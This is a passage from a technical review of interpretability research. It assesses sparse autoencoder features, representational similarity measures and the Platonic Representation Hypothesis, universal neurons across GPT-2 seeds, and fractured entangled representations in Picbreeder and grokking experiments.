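Peng and colleagues defend SAEs on other grounds. They argue that SAEs did well in tasks that involved discovering unknown concepts and badly in tasks where someone already knew which concept to look for. For example, researchers trained an SAE on representations of news headlines, picked out the features that predicted how many readers a headline attracted, and had a language model describe those features. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods, including asking a language model directly, and people rated the hypotheses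 as more helpful.

The distinction explains the mixed record well, but the headline example doesn't show whether SAEs recover a network's own features. Once a feature has suggested that headlines about protests attract readers, anyone can label the headlines and check without the SAE. Peng and colleagues count this as an advantage, because an unreliable feature then does little harm. But it also means that the hypothesis can be correct even if "protest" isn't one of the network's own features.

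Their other main example does depend on the network. Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of the SAE to study how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and a feature for "rabbit" was already active before the model began the second line. Interventions confirmed that the model was planning ahead for the rhyme. Without the dictionary, nobody would have known to look for a "rabbit" feature at that point. In both this study and the one on how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters, researchers got the idea from the dictionary and then found evidence for it by experimenting on the network.

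SAEs can also suggest how training shaped two networks differently. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) compares CLIP, trained on images with captions, and DINOv2, trained on images alone. CLIP had a feature for Brazil that responded to the flag, views of Rio de Janeiro and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu. The closest feature in DINOv2 also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but it responded most strongly to images of lamps. Stevens and colleagues conclude that training with captions gives a network cultural concepts that images alone don't. That is plausible, but each dictionary had only 24,576 features. A concept can be missing from a dictionary of 34 million features and still be present in the network, so its absence from a much smaller one is weak evidence that the network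 lacks it.

### What an SAE would have to pass

Korznikov and colleagues propose that anyone who presents a new type of SAE should, at minimum, train the three restricted versions on the same data, run every test on all of them with several seeds, and report the gap between the new SAE and the restricted versions separately for each test. This would show when a partly random dictionary can match the new SAE's score, but a large gap still wouldn't show that a particular feature belongs to the network.

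To show that a feature, such as the one for errors in code, is the network's own, researchers have to test the feature itself. An SAE trained on a randomised copy of the network should have no similar feature. If it does, the feature may come from the text rather than from learning. The feature should reappear when researchers train the SAE with new seeds and at other sizes. It should also respond to new kinds of error, including ones that a more specific feature covers. Removing it at its natural strength should make the network worse at predicting what follows faulty code, while barely changing its predictions on other text. This effect should be larger than that of removing the best feature from a restricted SAE. To support a claim about the whole dictionary, researchers would have to run these tests on a random sample of features and report how many pass. They would also have to examine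 the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, since rare features are the most likely to be there.

Size is the hardest of these conditions to meet. A single feature for San Francisco and a set of eleven narrower ones might each respond reliably and have the expected effect on the output. If both pass every other test, experiments on the network can't show which list is correct, so how finely to divide the network's features is partly the researcher's choice.

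## Do equally good networks share the same internal organisation?

Equally good networks share only part of their internal organisation. Networks that perform well tend to represent the same inputs as broadly alike, but two networks with identical outputs can compute them in very different ways. Researchers can study this similarity without knowing any network's true features, because they only have to compare one network with another.

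### Two measures that can disagree

The twelfth neuron of one network need not correspond to the twelfth neuron of another, and the two may have different numbers of neurons. Most measures therefore compare how the networks relate inputs to each other. Run the same inputs through both. Let Kᵢⱼ be the inner product of the activations for inputs i and j in one network, and Lᵢⱼ the same quantity in the other. With K̄ and L̄ as the tables after centring, centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

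Σᵢⱼ K̄ᵢⱼL̄ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ K̄ᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ²)

This is 1 if the tables match up to scale, and rotating either network's neurons doesn't change it.

The other common measure lists each input's k nearest neighbours in both networks and takes the share of the k that appear on both lists, averaged over inputs. Suppose two networks each place six inputs along a line:

| | Cat | Dog | Wolf | Car | Van | Truck |
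|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| Network B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 23 | 21 |

CKA is 0.97 because both networks leave a wide gap between animals and vehicles, and that gap dominates the tables. With k = 1, the neighbour score is 0 because each of the six inputs has a different nearest neighbour in the two networks. The cat's, for example, is the dog in network A and the wolf in network B. With k = 2, the score is 1 because, in both networks, every animal's two nearest neighbours are the other two animals, and every vehicle's are the other two vehicles.

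### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that networks trained on different objectives and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. On this view, images and text are different shadows of the same world.

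The main test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. It compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision network with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, for every pair of layers, and kept the highest score. The language models had learned to predict text, and one of the three families had also been fine-tuned. Among the vision networks, MAE and DINOv2 learned without labels, CLIP learned from captions, and others learned from ImageNet labels.

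The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision networks. The highest score was 0.16, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance, so even the best pairs shared fewer than two of ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with much left to explain. They also compared 78 vision networks with one another, including 60 that had learned without labels by matching views of images. Networks that could solve more tasks agreed more.

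They propose three causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which would make needlessly complex representations less likely.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also gives a derivation for an idealised world in which every observation corresponds to exactly one event. In that world, certain contrastive objectives make the inner product of two representations equal to their pointwise mutual information plus a constant, much as in word2vec. This quantity depends only on how often events occur together, so images and text would lead to the same table of inner products. Real images and captions don't meet the condition, because captions leave out most of what a picture contains,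 and pictures can't express some ideas, such as a belief in freedom of speech. Longer captions did increase the agreement, as expected from this argument.

### What survives correction

A similarity score can rise with the size of the networks even if they have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, considered two layers of d and d′ neurons with independent random activations of variance 1. Measured on n inputs, the squared covariances between their neurons add up to

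d d′ / (n − 1)

on average, so CKA between unrelated layers grows with their width. In the Wikipedia test, the widest layers had eight times as many neurons as there were pictures. Deeper networks also supply more pairs of layers, which raises the best score by luck alone. The chance level of the neighbour score for a single pair of layers is k/(n − 1), whatever their width.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and recomputed the best score over all layers. They repeated this many times to find the level τ that only about 5% of shuffles exceed. A raw score s then becomes

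(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if s is below τ. For example, a score of 0.5 with τ at 0.4 becomes 0.17.

The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and a language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the neighbour score's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on distances or a common global layout.

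*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. It joins each network's points into the tree with the smallest total length, then counts the links that two networks' trees share. After the same correction for chance, all 204 pairs of vision and language models scored above chance, and more capable models generally agreed more. Results for video and text were similar.

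The tree is less global than it sounds, because it links each point to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the total. This helps explain why the tree score and the neighbour score had a correlation of 0.97.

You and colleagues then required shared links to have similar lengths as well. If a link's length is ℓ in one network and ℓ′ in the other, after putting both on a common scale, it counts

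exp(−|log ℓ − log ℓ′| / τ)

where τ now sets the tolerance. At τ = 0.1, a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.39. The scores fell to 39% of their original level for neighbours and 35% for trees, and at τ = 0.01 to about 6% for both. The trend with capability also flattened. These figures are roughly what one would get if shared links differed in length by 15 to 20% on average. The distances thus agree approximately, but better models don't seem to bring them much closer to an exact match.

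The size of the test set is a more serious problem. With 1,024 assorted pictures, an item's ten nearest neighbours may have little to do with it, because nothing closer is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, gave the same items more candidates to choose from. They used DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, a language model trained on text alone:

| Candidates | Shared neighbours, k = 10 | Shared neighbours, k = 1 |
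|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

With more candidates to choose from, a vision network can match a photograph of a car to another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their neighbours differ even though both are sensible. Agreement stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues instead increased k, the number of neighbours compared, to 1% of the candidates. The original k of 10 was also about 1% of the candidates, so the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found is agreement about broad categories. The study by You and colleagues used the same small set, so it has the same limitation.

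Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still shared 35 to 62% of their neighbours in the larger sets, so adding candidates doesn't inevitably cause such a fall. One of these pairs was DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP, which had learned from captions, so networks with quite different training can organise images in closely similar ways.

Vision and language networks still differ when the captions are better. Koepke and colleagues had an AI model describe ImageNet photographs in up to 500 words, and agreement between the two kinds of network stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. They then measured the rank correlation between two networks' full sets of distances. The correlation between vision and language networks was only 51 to 58% of that between vision networks, compared with 83 to 92% when agreement was measured with CKA. The agreement was concentrated in the three strongest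 directions of variation. The rank correlation was 0.75 with only those directions and 0.55 with all of them.

The upward trend has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models and plotted agreement against scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. The old trend line predicted newer models' agreement less accurately than their average would have. This was also true for models without fine-tuning. The trend partly continued on benchmarks closer to next-word prediction.

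### Neurons that recur across seeds

Two networks can agree about categories without having any matching neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) looked for matching neurons in five copies of GPT-2, trained to predict text starting from different random weights. The study correlated the activations of every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens. Between 1 and 5% of neurons had a counterpart that consistently fired on the same inputs.

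These neurons usually had clear interpretations, and some had recognisable functions, such as switching off an attention head or making the model's next-word prediction more or less certain. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked such neurons through training. They appeared early, more than 80% of them still had counterparts at later stages, and removing them significantly raised the model's loss.

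Some readable neurons recur across networks trained without labels, and the networks use them. But at least 95% of neurons did not recur. Many of the same features could still be present in all five networks, spread over neurons in different ways. Sparse autoencoders don't show whether they are, because the features they find change with the autoencoder's random seed.

### One skull, two networks

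Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that a network can perform well despite poor internal organisation. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis describes two flaws. In a fractured representation, separate parts of the network do the same job in different contexts, when one part could do it in all of them. In an entangled representation, things that should be independent affect each other. For example, changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the trees in the background. An ideal representation would be unified and factored, with one mechanism for each job and no interference between mechanisms.

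The evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture is drawn by a small network that takes each pixel's x and y coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and picked the parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then mutated the networks' weights and occasionally added neurons or connections. One line of descent produced a picture of a skull.

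NEAT's networks have irregular connections, so Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an ordinary layered one that draws exactly the same picture. They then trained a second network with the same layered design, starting from new random weights and using gradient descent to reproduce the skull. This is technically supervised training, because the targets are the colours of a single picture. The trained network's skull looked identical to the original.

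Because the inputs are positions on a grid, each neuron's activations also form a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, neurons showed irregular patches, and symmetry appeared only in the final output.

Changing single weights also affected the two networks differently. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, while changes to the trained network distorted the picture in ways that had no apparent meaning. The researchers chose examples that showed each network at its best, and also published the full set.

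Two formulas for a pair of eyes illustrate the difference. If g is a narrow bump around zero, the brightness at horizontal position x could be

g(|x| − 0.3) or g(x − 0.3) + g(x + 0.3)

Both formulas draw the same picture, with eyes at 0.3 and −0.3. The formula on the left has a single mechanism for both eyes, so replacing 0.3 with 0.4 moves both and the face stays symmetric. The formula on the right contains 0.3 twice, once for each eye, so changing one of them moves only one eye.

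Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network had tidy features that didn't line up with its neurons. The disorder remained when they looked at principal components and at changes along random directions in weight space. It also appeared in networks that used only ReLU, and for two other Picbreeder images.

The two networks clearly differ, but the comparison favours the evolved one. Both are tiny, and the trained network had to fit only one picture, so nothing in its data could separate a general rule about skulls from a coincidence of that skull. The evolved network was among the most notable finds on a site where people had selected appealing pictures for many generations. It also produced the picture that the other network was trained to copy, so at least one tidy way of drawing it had to exist. There is no such guarantee for a photograph or a page of text.

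### Are tangled networks inevitable?

Later experiments suggest that part of the disorder comes from the set-up. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network, gave it new random weights and trained it by gradient descent. Many neurons became roughly symmetric. They also cut a dense network from 5,477 weights to 343 by repeatedly removing neurons that nearly duplicated others, and this too gave more regular features. Three standard methods of pruning to the same size did not produce this improvement.

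To score each network, Do and colleagues changed its weights one at a time and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object. The depth at which the score peaked differed between pictures. So gradient descent can find partly organised solutions, but seemingly only when the network has suitable depth and wiring.

Having people choose the Picbreeder images may matter less than one would think. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reports a version in which AI models made the choices. The resulting skull network was less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but it had no separate controls for features such as the mouth and eyes. The paper notes that the algorithm also differed, with NEAT replacing gradient descent, so the source of the improvement is unclear. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 result in which NEAT had to reproduce a fixed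 Picbreeder image without human guidance, and its networks became much more bloated than the originals. A fixed target may therefore be part of the problem whatever the algorithm.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) tried to induce regularity directly. The team included two of the researchers behind the original hypothesis. They trained a small autoencoder to compress the main network's activations, and penalised the main network when the compression failed. The autoencoder learned only from the activations it already reconstructed best, to keep it from adapting to the irregular ones. For a Picbreeder butterfly, this gave more symmetric neurons, though not with every random seed. The network also drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

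They also tested a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with answers computed by a program. Such networks memorise their training problems quickly and only much later start solving new ones, a delay known as grokking. With weight decay alone, the median network took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems. Adding the best version of the penalty reduced the median to 8,000 steps.

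That is a large improvement, but regularity may not fully explain it. In one set-up, an autoencoder with fixed random weights, which had learned nothing about regular patterns, cut the time to 33,000 steps. In another, this kind of autoencoder kept seven of eight networks from generalising within the time allowed. Sheppard and colleagues have shown that gradient descent doesn't have to produce the irregular networks that Kumar and colleagues found, but only in a very small transformer.

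### Evidence from larger models

For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on inconsistent answers as evidence. GPT-3, an early language model pretrained on text, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but in all three trials it counted ten animals among three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They take this as clear evidence that it used different procedures for objects and animals. But a single procedure for adding could also fail if it received the wrong numbers. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, though Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that its answers can't show whether it had one general procedure or more separate ones.

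Studies of internal mechanisms are better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of a transformer trained on Othello moves. The transformer updated its record of the board with many narrow rules, including one that applied only when a player had just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 were occupied. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study in which a Claude model, pretrained and then fine-tuned, added 36 and 59 partly by making a rough estimate. That example is less convincing because an estimate can be one step of a general method.

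### How both findings can be true

The Othello network uses many separate rules to update a single, readable representation of the board. Two such networks could therefore represent positions in very similar ways while using different rules.

Similarity scores can't detect the disorder that Kumar and colleagues describe, because they compare activations on ordinary inputs without changing the network. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent on observed data but disagree under intervention. Rotating a representation also doesn't change CKA or the neighbour score, just as it doesn't change estimates of dimension, so these scores can't show whether each neuron has a single function. Even a perfect score wouldn't rule out the disorder, and the scores between vision and language models are far from perfect.

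Shared data can also produce agreement. Two language models trained on much of the same web text should both arrange the months in a ring, even if only one of them uses the ring to calculate dates. Koepke and colleagues say the broad agreement they found is to be expected from overlapping internet data. Real text overrepresents whatever people like to write about, so matching its statistics is not the same as matching reality, although the two are equivalent in the idealised world of Huh and colleagues. Networks can therefore reach the same representation every time, which Nelson and colleagues call statistical identifiability, even if that representation is distorted.

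To separate these explanations, researchers would have to edit networks as well as compare them. They could generate stories in which characters add up many kinds of objects, then train small language models on the stories from different seeds until all predict equally well. They would measure shared neighbours at several values of k, correcting for chance and using untrained networks as a baseline. They would then find the direction that carries the total in stories about pencils and confirm that shifting it changes the answer. If one mechanism handles both pencils and geese, the same shift should also change the answer in stories about geese. If it doesn't, the mechanism is fractured. If the shift also changes a character's name, the total and the name are entangled.

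A second group of networks would learn from stories with the same arithmetic but different word statistics, with geese in classrooms and pencils on farms. If the arithmetic produces the agreement, networks from the two groups should arrange totals in similar ways, and an edit should still work after a linear map translates it from one network to the other. If the agreement comes from the word statistics, it should be much weaker between the groups than within them. If neighbour scores are high but edits fail to carry over from pencils to geese, both hypotheses would be right about the same networks. The editing test needs no new training, so researchers could also run it on large open models.
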